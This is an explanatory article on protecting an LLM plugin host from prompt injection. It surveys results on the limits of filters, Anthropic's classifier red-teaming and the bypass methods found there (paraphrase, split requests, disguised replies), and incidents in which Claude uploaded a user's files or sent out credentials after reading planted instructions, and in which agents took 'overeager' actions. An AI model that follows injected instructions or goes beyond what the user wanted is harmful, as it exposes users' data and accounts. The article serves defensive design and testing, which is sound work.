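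Filtering can easily damage names and ordinary words in other scripts. The Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" contains an invisible joining character, and deleting it changes how the word looks. Persian uses a similar character inside many words. A 2023 Unicode Consortium draft of the standard describes the limited contexts in which software should accept such characters, and a host can follow those rules instead of deleting every joining character. A ban on mixed scripts would also reject legitimate text, because a Russian review may well give a kettle's brand name in Latin letters.

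Computer code is even easier to damage. Removing extra spaces can change what a Python program does, and NFKC can change the text inside quotation marks. If a programming tutorial shows encoded HTML, decoding turns the example into real HTML. A plugin that handles code should declare which fields contain it, so that the host can forward those fields unchanged and decode a working copy.

### Where normalisation stops

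Encodings have published rules, so two programs that follow them get the same result, but no comparable rules exist for meaning. Suppose the kettle shop doesn't want its chat to repeat old prices from reviews. A simple pattern finds "£30", and a longer one also finds "thirty pounds". To recognise "as much as three cinema tickets" as a price, the validator needs information about roughly what a ticket costs. A validator that caught every such phrase would need much of the model's general knowledge.

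### The argument about meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examine whether any filter can reliably judge text by its meaning. They define a filter as a function that returns a text unchanged if it belongs to a permitted set, and otherwise returns a permitted text, such as a refusal. Membership in the set can depend on a text's form (syntactic) or its meaning (semantic).

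Glukhov and colleagues first consider programs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, establishes that no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that must judge what the code in a prompt would do faces this problem. However, the theorem assumes idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't technically apply to real ones, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Even where the theorem applies, a cautious filter can refuse any program it can't analyse.

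Their main proof is about the model's replies, and it holds for texts of limited length. It has three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible rewriting that a user describes.
- The filter doesn't know which rewritings the user can reverse.
- A rewritten version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can reverse the rewriting.

Given any forbidden text and any permitted text, some reversible rewriting turns the first into the second. A filter that receives the permitted text can't rule out that it is a rewritten version of the forbidden one, so by the last assumption the filter must forbid it. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so a filter that forbids any text must forbid every text.

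The proof is valid, but it treats a text as forbidden if it could have any hidden meaning. "The kettle boils quickly" could be a code for a customer's address, but a visitor who asked about kettles has no key to decode it, so the shop can reasonably accept that risk. The assumptions are more realistic for a malicious plugin that writes a prompt and also receives the model's answer, because its developer could arrange a code in advance. Glukhov and colleagues state that the proof doesn't extend to filters on a model's input.

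Prompts that are harmless separately can be harmful together. One plugin might ask a visitor for a street name, another for a house number and another for a town. Each request could pass a check on its own, but the answers together give a home address. Checking the whole conversation at once helps if it contains all the requests, but no single check covers requests made in separate sessions.

This method has limits too, because somebody has to know how the parts fit together and ask for the right ones. But Glukhov and colleagues point out that a person doesn't have to combine the parts, because if the model's outputs are instructions to an email service, the service may combine them into a harmful action. They conclude that developers should treat filtering as a computer security problem and control what each component may access, instead of relying on better text classifiers.

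### A limit on filters that are faster than the model

A result from cryptography applies to input filters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that runs much faster than the model and has to accept nearly all ordinary prompts. The filter's developer can send test prompts to the model but has no access to its internals.

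Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a chosen amount of work to solve. The creator multiplies two prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks another number, *r*. To find the solution, one squares *r* and keeps the remainder after division by *n*, then does the same with the result, *t* times in all:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

As far as anyone knows, a person without *p* and *q* has to do the squarings one after another. The creator can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, with p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 6, *n* is 33 and the six squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. The shortcut also gives 16, because 2^6 is 64, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 20, and 2^4 is 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a very large *t*.

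The proof then goes roughly as follows:

1. A program that writes ordinary prompts uses random numbers to choose its words.
2. Ball and colleagues replace the random numbers with a puzzle and a harmful request that only the puzzle's solution can unlock. Until somebody solves the puzzle, these numbers look random too, so the program still writes what looks like an ordinary prompt.
3. They define a model that recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the request. On ordinary prompts, it almost always behaves like the model they started with.
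4. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish these prompts from ordinary ones, so it can't block them without blocking ordinary prompts as well.

The proof assumes that such puzzles are slow to solve, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. If they are, no fast external filter can protect every possible model. The model in the kettle shop may not have this weakness, because Ball and colleagues had to construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles. They accept that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses that once looked artificial have caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million through an Ethereum contract in 2016.

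The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds that an outside filter ought to work whatever is inside the model, so one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on a filter for models it can't inspect. It is weaker for a host that knows which model it uses and can test the filter and model together.

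The theorem also requires a large difference in speed between the filter and the model. Formally, it covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than *t* raised to some power less than one. If the power were one half, a puzzle of a million steps would defeat filters that take far fewer than a thousand steps. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a filter that always uses a tenth of the model's computation. In the conference version, Ball and colleagues conclude that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability, but this goes further than the theorem.

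Some of their other results apply to stronger filters. Even a filter with as much computing power as the model fails if the attacker and the model share a secret key, though this requires a model that cooperates with the attacker. Filters that rewrite prompts face a similar limit if they may only make edits small enough for a hidden watermark in the text to survive. That result doesn't cover a validator that replaces most of a prompt, but such a validator may remove what the plugin needed to communicate.

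Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the work to general readers. The headline is fair if it means that external filters can't be guaranteed to work for every model. The theorem doesn't show how often a particular filter will fail, which only experiments can measure.

### Constitutional Classifiers under attack

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran one of the largest public experiments. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the reply as the model writes it. A separate model generates training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

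Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. About 183 took an active part. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per successful method. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

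None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five. The most effective methods were rewording questions to seem harmless, which is another case of the paraphrase problem, and producing very long answers, which earned points from the automatic grader. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

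The prototype was far too strict for real use, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic had also made a mistake in connecting it, so users could still receive up to 128 more tokens after the reply classifier detected harmful content. This made one report look at first like a complete success. A host can make the same mistake with a good validator if its software keeps sending text after a refusal.

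In a smaller comparison, checking the prompt stopped most of the attacks that got past ordinary safety training. The researchers reran a tenth of the participants' prompts on several versions of the system. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% when a second classifier also checked the reply.

### Larger filters and transformed training examples

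When the filter and the model interpret the same input differently, an obvious remedy is a more capable filter. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones consistently caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. This doesn't contradict Ball and colleagues, whose main theorem covers only filters much faster than the model.

Developers can also train the filter on rewritten text. Anthropic translated and paraphrased its training examples and applied known jailbreak methods to them. Using more kinds of transformation generally improved the classifiers. The researchers also tested a later version on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used transformations absent from its training. The model with classifiers refused over 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% for the model without them.

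That later version was also much more practical. It raised refusals on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But it targeted only chemical weapons, and people spent their thousands of hours attacking a different version. With the wider list of subjects from the public test, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of production traffic. The low refusal rate and the public test result therefore come from different systems.

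### Checking the prompt and the reply together

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in this design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could split a harmful request among harmless-looking parts of a longer text. Attackers could also get the model to disguise its reply, sometimes so that only someone with the prompt could understand it. A classifier that checks only the reply is unlikely to catch that kind of disguise.

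Disguises can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered a set of difficult science questions with 74.2% accuracy, but this fell to 49% when the researchers applied one disguise and 32.3% when they applied another. The drop varies too much for a host to rely on it for protection.

To counter these disguises, Anthropic used an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with its prompt. Glukhov and colleagues noted that their strict proof about replies doesn't apply to filters that use both the prompt and the reply, though such filters can still miss harmless parts that combine into something harmful. The exchange classifier takes 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the compute needed with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better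 classifier.

The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the model's activations, the internal numbers it produces as it processes text. This comes closest to removing the need for a separate model to read the text, since the probe uses the main model's own processing. It also adds almost no computation because the main model has already produced the activations. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

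| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Found per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100%) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

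A serious weakness here means a method that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, no one found a method that worked on all eight. Anthropic measured the system's refusal rate on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage.

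The savings are clear, but the ranking by security is less certain. If testers found weaknesses at the same rate as in the first system, they would find 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, but by chance they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but skilled testers outside it did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

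This approach could also work for Google's Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier research in which a probe backed by a language-model classifier achieved most of the classifier's performance with little more compute than the probe alone.

Most plugin hosts can't use a probe themselves. A host that uses a provider's model over the internet receives only text and can't see the model's activations, so only the provider can add a probe. A host that runs an open model on its own servers could train one, but it would need many labelled examples of hostile plugin text.

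Anthropic's results also don't transfer directly to plugin text. A classifier for weapons questions can learn to recognise a fairly definite subject, whereas "recommend another brand" is an attack only when it comes from the wrong source. A host should test a probe or an exchange classifier on text from its own plugins before relying on it.

### Accepting less text

A host can also reduce how much free text the validator has to interpret. Glukhov and colleagues propose a strict form of this, in which only a small set of approved prompts or replies may pass. Other software handles the variable parts, such as a name or a date, outside the main model. Because the set is finite, people can check all of it in advance. If the model's answers are also fixed, a table of stored answers could replace the model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result would be far less useful than an ordinary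 language model.

A plugin host doesn't have to go that far. Registered templates keep the instructions fixed, and the host can narrow the free-text slots where the task allows it. The review summariser, for instance, could sort comments into a fixed list of topics and send the model only counts, such as "31 buyers mention fast boiling and 5 mention noise". A small classifier without any tools could do the sorting. A hostile review might still distort a count, but none of its wording would reach the model. The summary would leave out any detail not covered by the list, such as three buyers' reports that the lid had melted.

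## Combining the check with other protections

Even with narrow slots and a good classifier, some hostile text will get past the validator. Defence in depth means using several protections so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. A developer can judge each protection by what it would stop after the validator has made a mistake.

Suppose the kettle shop's assistant can now look up a visitor's past orders, send email and issue refunds, as well as summarise reviews. The validator then passes a review containing an instruction to email the visitor's order history to a stranger.

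### What can still stop the attack

The model may ignore the instruction, because providers train their models to resist injections. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an article from May 2026, gives a success rate of roughly 0.1% for single injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The host doesn't have to build this protection, but it can't adjust it either, and the protection may change whenever the host switches models.

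Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task requires. If the model that reads reviews has no email tool, it can't email the order history to anyone. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C cites a version of this rule from an online discussion between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who writes a review can't look up other customers' orders, so a model reading that review shouldn't be able to either.

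A host can use provenance labels to apply this rule automatically. When text labelled as a review enters the model's context, the host withdraws the tools for orders, email and refunds. If the visitor then asks for a refund, the host starts a new context without the reviews. This is a bit inconvenient, but it works even if nobody has recognised the review as hostile.

Rules on tool calls can use the same labels. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes information flow control, which tracks how data moves through an agent's work. One such system, Fides, prevents untrusted sources from triggering high-privilege actions. In the shop, a rule could forbid the assistant from emailing any address that came from a review.

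Such a rule can easily be too broad, as Anthropic found with Claude Cowork, an agent that works on files in a folder the user selects. Cowork could connect only to approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service. Someone outside the company reported an attack in which a file in the folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to that account. The network check allowed the upload because the address was on the approved list. Anthropic concluded that approving an address also approves every function available at that address, and it now rejects requests that don't carry Cowork's own session token. A shop rule that allowed email to "any registered customer" would have the same weakness, since an attacker can register.

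An output check tests the model's reply or its proposed action. It could stop an email that contains order numbers, or remove links to unknown websites, since a link's address can carry private data. The check has to run before the host acts because, as Anthropic points out, once an injection has made an agent send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call.

### Asking the user

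The host could ask the visitor to approve the email. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, originally asked permission in this way before writing files, running commands or using the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so this figure doesn't show how often users missed a harmful one, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention as the number of requests grew. It then put the tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which most actions need no permission, and the number of requests fell by 84%.

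Anthropic later added a mode in which a classifier makes many of these decisions. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic recommends using the mode inside a sandbox rather than as a replacement for one.

Approval works best when requests are rare and the person can judge them. A visitor can answer "Send your order history to this address?" if the host displays the full address. The host should write that question itself, because a model that has read the hostile review might describe the email misleadingly.

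### Separating untrusted text from control

A stricter approach keeps outside text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

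One of these designs, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. The privileged model plans the work and can use tools, while outside text goes only to the quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under variable names, so the privileged model can pass an answer to a tool without reading it.

CaMeL, the system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), takes this further by having the privileged model write a complete program. If a visitor asked the shop to email her a summary of the kettle's reviews, a system of this type would work as follows:

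1. The privileged model receives the visitor's request and writes a short program. The program fetches the reviews, asks a quarantined model to summarise them, and emails the summary to the address on the visitor's account.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the forty reviews.
3. The quarantined model reads the reviews and returns a paragraph.
4. The software emails the paragraph to the address the program specifies.

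The hostile instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which has no email tool and no access to orders. It can't change the recipient either, because the program existed before any model read the reviews. But it can still change the summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this in a similar example, where an injection in a calendar can alter the text of an email but not its recipient. The design would therefore protect the order history, but an instruction to recommend another brand could still succeed, so the validator remains useful against that kind of attack.

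Another of the six designs limits the damage to the summary by using a separate quarantined model for each review and reducing the reviews to counts, similar to the fixed list of topics suggested for the summariser. A hostile review can then change its own contribution to the counts but not those of the other thirty-nine reviews.

These designs make agents less flexible. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls this kind of isolation effective but notes that it makes systems more complex and limits how well an agent can combine information from different sources. A request such as "follow the return instructions in the manufacturer's email" is especially hard to handle, because the privileged model has to write the program before any model has read the email. These designs also need more computation, since reading forty reviews separately takes forty model calls.

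Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this tradeoff. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current language models, so they recommend building agents for particular applications instead. That suits the kettle shop, whose assistant performs only a few tasks, but a general assistant with hundreds of plugins would have to give up much more.

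### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose the shop has three layers. The validator misses 10% of attacks, the model follows 5% of injected instructions, and the rules on tool calls let through 20% of harmful actions. If the failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Out of 1,000 hostile prompts, one would succeed. This is the usual argument for defence in depth, and it depends heavily on the protections failing independently of each other.

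Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 prompts, or 2%, defeat all three layers for a shared reason. Each layer's own miss rate stays the same, so the validator still misses 100 prompts in total, which leaves 80 among the other 980. The model follows 30 of those 980, and the tool rules let through 180. If these remaining failures are independent, the number of the 980 that gets past everything is:

980 × (80/980) × (30/980) × (180/980) ≈ 0.45

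Adding the 20 gives about 20.45 successful attacks per 1,000, or roughly 2.05%. This is twenty times the first estimate, even though testing each layer on its own would give the same results in both cases.

A fourth layer that misses 10% of attacks but shares the other layers' weakness would reduce the total only from 20.45 to 20.04. A layer that misses half of all attacks would reduce it to about 10.2 if its failures were unrelated to those of the other layers.

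### Why layers fail together

The most obvious cause is a shared base model. If the shop uses the same model as its assistant and to judge incoming text, wording that misleads the assistant may well mislead the judge. Shared training data can have a similar effect even when the models differ. Two classifiers trained on the same public collection of attacks are likely to perform poorly on the same unfamiliar attacks.

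Layers can also rely on the same assumption. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions but also asked Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Both the model's training and the classifiers rely on the user's wishes to determine what is suspicious, and here the user had entered the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network connections and file access would have stopped the attack.

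A malicious plugin whose instructions the host has approved creates a similar problem. The instructions pass validation because they match the registered template, and the model follows them because they arrive as part of the application. A rule that blocks the review plugin from accessing order data doesn't depend on the validator or the model.

Hostile text can reach the tools that people use to investigate it. When Anthropic's staff shared the phishing prompt in Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the staff added a marker to the discussion that would help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt. The shop's owner should likewise be careful about asking an assistant with email access to summarise the queue of suspicious reviews.

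A developer can find layers that differ by comparing what each one examines. The validator examines incoming text, a tool rule examines a proposed action, and a firewall examines a network connection. Two text classifiers differ much less, since both examine text. Running the layers in separate processes also helps, because a crash can stop both checks if they share a process.

The most informative measure of a new layer is the share it stops of the attacks that existing layers miss. In Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension, injections succeeded in 8.0% of cases against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards, and 1.4% with its improved safeguards. The older safeguards therefore stopped about one in twenty of the attacks that the model would have missed, and the improved ones stopped more than four in five. These shares are approximate, because Anthropic used an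 attacker that adapts over 100 attempts in each environment and may have found different attacks in each test.

### What happens when an attacker tries again

A small chance per attempt becomes a larger one when somebody keeps trying. If every attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker can learn from failures, which raises the chance of success, but some targets may resist every attempt, which lowers the overall rate. Published results include both effects. Anthropic's 2026 article reports a success rate of 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts against Claude Opus 4.7. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives success rates for single and repeated attempts against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. VentureBeat gives both rates for Claude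 Opus 4.6 controlling a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol (Schneier) | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th | Almost 100% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. In the first row, rounding could explain the whole gap, since a true rate of 0.06% would lead to about 5.8% after 100 attempts. The gaps in the other rows are too large for rounding to explain, which suggests that successes are concentrated in certain situations, where a host faces a much higher risk than average.

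Newer models are getting better at resisting attacks. Schneier reports a 2.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, which is lower than GPT 5.6 Sol's rate for a single attempt. But the setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that safeguards reduced the success rate for Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%, while in a constrained coding environment none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

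In a plugin host, an attacker can try again with each new review. One hostile review may also count as many attempts, because the model reads it whenever a visitor asks about the kettle.

### The argument over a 95% filter

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison is deeply suspicious of products that vendors sell as guardrails. He writes that vendors almost always claim these products catch "95% of attacks" or similar, and that in web application security, 95% is "very much a failing grade".

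He is comparing this with flaws that have a complete fix, which holds however many times an attacker tries. If a filter stops 95% of independent attempts, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting through within 14 tries. If the other 5% are instead particular wordings that always work, the attacker needs to find only one and can keep using it. An attacker can also try attacks that the vendor didn't include when measuring the 95%.

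Willison (2026) makes a similar point about a system that had withstood 6,000 injection attempts. He still advises against production systems in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed. Even without one, some risk could remain. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 6,000 failures would rule out a success rate above about 0.05% with 95% confidence. At 0.05%, an attacker would have nearly a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

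Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call filters heuristic and without guarantees, but agree that they make attacks harder, because an attacker has to deceive both the filter and the model. Anthropic favours inspecting tool results before they reach the model, despite the delay and the errors. Schneier accepts that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but notes that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

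Both sides agree that filters miss attacks. Their more important disagreement is about how people behave once they have a filter. Suppose a filter stops 95% of attacks, and the shop's owner feels safe enough to add the refund tool. If each successful attack now costs more than twenty times as much as before, the expected loss is higher than without the filter. Willison's objection is persuasive against a host that grants access because it has a filter, but much weaker against one that would grant the same access anyway and uses the filter to reduce the number of bad summaries.

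### What official guidance recommends

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications on 4 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row. Relatively few incidents have been recorded so far, so the ranking reflects what practitioners expect as well as what has happened.

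In a December 2025 article published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He recommends relying mainly on safeguards that don't use a language model and that limit what the system can do. He advises caution about filters for known bad phrases and about any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection. He adds that an application that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

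Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with the NCSC and agencies from the US, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend injection filters, but say strong input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks. They also call for overlapping layers of protection, minimal permissions, and human approval for high-stakes actions. Like Saltzer and Schroeder, they warn against relying on an old approval. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, a limit the shop's refund tool would probably exceed.

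The agencies and Willison seem to disagree about using a second agent as a safeguard. The guidance suggests having a second agent validate new tasks against policy before the first carries them out, while a post in Willison's series *Prompt injection* is titled "You can't solve AI security problems with more AI". A second agent could still be worthwhile as an extra layer, particularly if it uses a different model and never reads the outside text, but it shouldn't be the refund tool's only protection.

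The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect injections that make an agent take harmful actions. It advises evaluators to adapt their attacks to the system they are testing, because a system that resists known attacks may fail against new ones. This is a good reason to distrust a vendor's claim to stop 95% of attacks if the figure comes from testing a fixed list.

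### Uses of a filter that survive the criticism

Exact tests are the easiest to defend. For example, a rule that bars customer reviews from the system role has no miss rate in the usual sense, provided that the labels are right and every prompt goes through the check. Willison's objection to percentages therefore doesn't apply to it.

A classifier is also reasonable where a miss does little harm and the owner can correct it. One example is a biased kettle summary, which separating control from data does not prevent.

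The host can also use a suspicious score to reduce the assistant's privileges. If the validator flags a review, the host might remove the email tool for the rest of the conversation. A clean score should never unlock a tool, because an attacker whose text the validator missed could then exploit that tool.

The validator can also give early warning. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and he recommends watching for failed tool calls. Repeated flags on reviews from one account or text from one plugin are a similar signal. If the shop suspended the source after ten attempts instead of a hundred, the chance of success in the earlier calculation would fall from 9.5% to about 1%. This works only if the validator flags most of the failed attempts and the attacker can't open another account.

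None of these uses makes a filter enough to protect refunds, so the shop also needs limits that hold even when every text check fails. Its payment software could block any refund larger than the original payment, send money only to the card used for that payment, and require the owner's approval for refunds above a fixed amount.

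## Testing the check and keeping it in service

The shop's owner can test a refund limit by attempting one refund that is too large. The validator takes longer to test because prompts can bypass it, and it can reject good prompts or accept bad ones. Before running any test, the owner should write down what results would be acceptable. The first test should check whether every plugin-generated prompt reaches the validator, since its miss rate doesn't account for prompts that bypass it.

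### Finding prompts that go round the check

In a coverage test, the owner triggers every AI feature of every plugin once, using harmless text with a unique marker such as "coverage test 07". The owner then compares the validator's log with the model provider's usage record. If a request is in the usage record but not in the log, it bypassed the check.

For a quicker version, Axtolab recommends triggering each feature and seeing whether its plugin appears in Axtolab's dashboard. A plugin can be absent because it bypassed the check or because the feature failed, and the usage record helps to distinguish the two.

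The owner can't search the usage record for the marker. OpenAI's *Usage* lists request and token counts for each period, which the owner can group by key, project or model, but no prompt text. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* tracks tokens by the minute, hour or day. The owner therefore has to match entries by time, which is easiest on a private copy of the site with its own provider key:

1. List every AI feature, including bulk tools and scheduled jobs.
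2. Leave the site idle for ten minutes and note any requests that appear anyway.
3. Trigger the features a few minutes apart. Write down the time and whether each one produced an answer.
4. Compare these notes with the log and the usage record.

If a feature uses outside data, that data should contain a second marker, for instance in a test review. The owner can then confirm that the validator received the reviews as well as the plugin's instruction.

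Suppose a shop's site has ten plugins with 14 AI features. Eight plugins, with 12 of the features, use the host's model connection. The other two, a translation plugin and a chat plugin, have one feature each and use their own keys. The translation plugin uses a key from the shop's provider account, which the owner pasted into the settings. The chat plugin uses a key from its maker's account.

| Plugins | Features that answered | Found in the validator's log | Found in the shop's usage record |
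|---|---|---|---|
| Eight plugins on the host's connection | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Translation plugin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chat plugin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 12 | 13 |

The usage record reveals the translation plugin but not the chat plugin, whose requests count towards another company's account. The owner can detect the chat plugin only from the notes, because its feature answered but left no entry anywhere.

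Real totals are usually harder to compare, because one feature may call the model several times and WordPress also runs its prompt hook when a plugin only checks whether AI is available. It is better to look for individual features that have no log entry than to compare totals.

*HandL AI Connector Access Control*, a WordPress plugin that controls which other plugins may use AI, can log direct requests to known model providers and the plugin that probably made each one. However, it only detects requests made through WordPress's own web functions, and its list of providers is incomplete.

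After revoking the translation plugin's key, the owner should trigger the feature again and expect it to fail. The owner can also set the validator to refuse everything and repeat all 14 features with new markers. Any feature that still gets an answer has a route to a model that bypasses the validator, and this test finds both plugins without a usage record. If the validator is supposed to fail closed, the owner should also switch off the classifier and confirm that the validator refuses prompts while the classifier is down.

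### Measuring false blocks for each plugin

Next, the owner runs the validator on real, harmless prompts from the plugins and calculates a separate false block rate for each plugin. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, including 100 from a plugin that helps staff edit the shop's legal pages. If the validator blocks 40 of those 100 and 10 of the other 9,900, the overall rate is only 0.5%, but the rate for the legal-page plugin is 40%.

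The simplest classifier that Shire and Kim trained blocked 25% of harmless legal texts, but at most about 1% of harmless medical, financial and programming texts.

The format of a prompt can matter as much as its subject. Shire and Kim's best classifier blocked 38% of their full set of harmless prompts on security and related subjects. When they reformatted prompts from this set, for instance by wrapping them in JSON, the classifier blocked 81%. Plugins often send JSON, so the owner should test each prompt exactly as the plugin sends it.

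Somebody also has to read the blocked prompts, because a real attack among them would otherwise be counted as a false block. This is usually manageable. Two people who independently labelled 200 of Shire and Kim's prompts disagreed only once about whether a prompt was harmless.

### Measuring misses on unfamiliar attacks

To measure the miss rate, the owner needs a set of attacks that nobody has used to train the classifier, write the rules or choose the threshold. The set must contain all versions of an attack or none. If the classifier is trained on one wording and tested on a paraphrase, the result partly measures memory. Shire and Kim avoided this by assigning each example and all its variants to the same part of their data.

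The set should include each general class of transformed input that the host might receive, such as encoded text, other languages, paraphrases and text split over several messages. It should also include harmless examples transformed in the same ways, and the owner should calculate a miss rate for each class. One ready-made detector in Shire and Kim's comparison caught 97% of disguised attacks but also blocked every harmless prompt whose format they had changed, a fault that a test containing only attacks would have missed.

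The attacks should also match the subjects the plugins deal with. Another classifier in the study caught at least 99% of attacks worded for medicine, law or finance, but only 44% of those worded for programming.

### Why a fixed test set flatters a filter

*When Benchmarks Lie* compares two ways of testing classifiers. The usual test uses examples from the same datasets as the training examples. The stricter test uses a whole dataset that was held out of training, and is repeated with each dataset held out in turn.

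One classifier scored a randomly chosen hostile prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one 99.6% of the time in the usual test and 91.2% in the stricter one. Across four underlying models, the gap between the two tests was 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

One likely reason is that datasets have recognisable styles. Of the 17 datasets in the stricter test, six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so a classifier could often get the right answer by recognising the source. This may not be the whole explanation, because removing the features that depended most on particular datasets hardly changed the result.

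A test set also becomes less informative with use, because each time a developer keeps the version of the validator that scores best, the validator fits that set a little more closely. The owner should therefore set aside one test set for the final decision.

Attackers revise their text until it works. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that the success rate of attacks on one AI agent rose from 11% to 81% after testers adapted the attacks to it.

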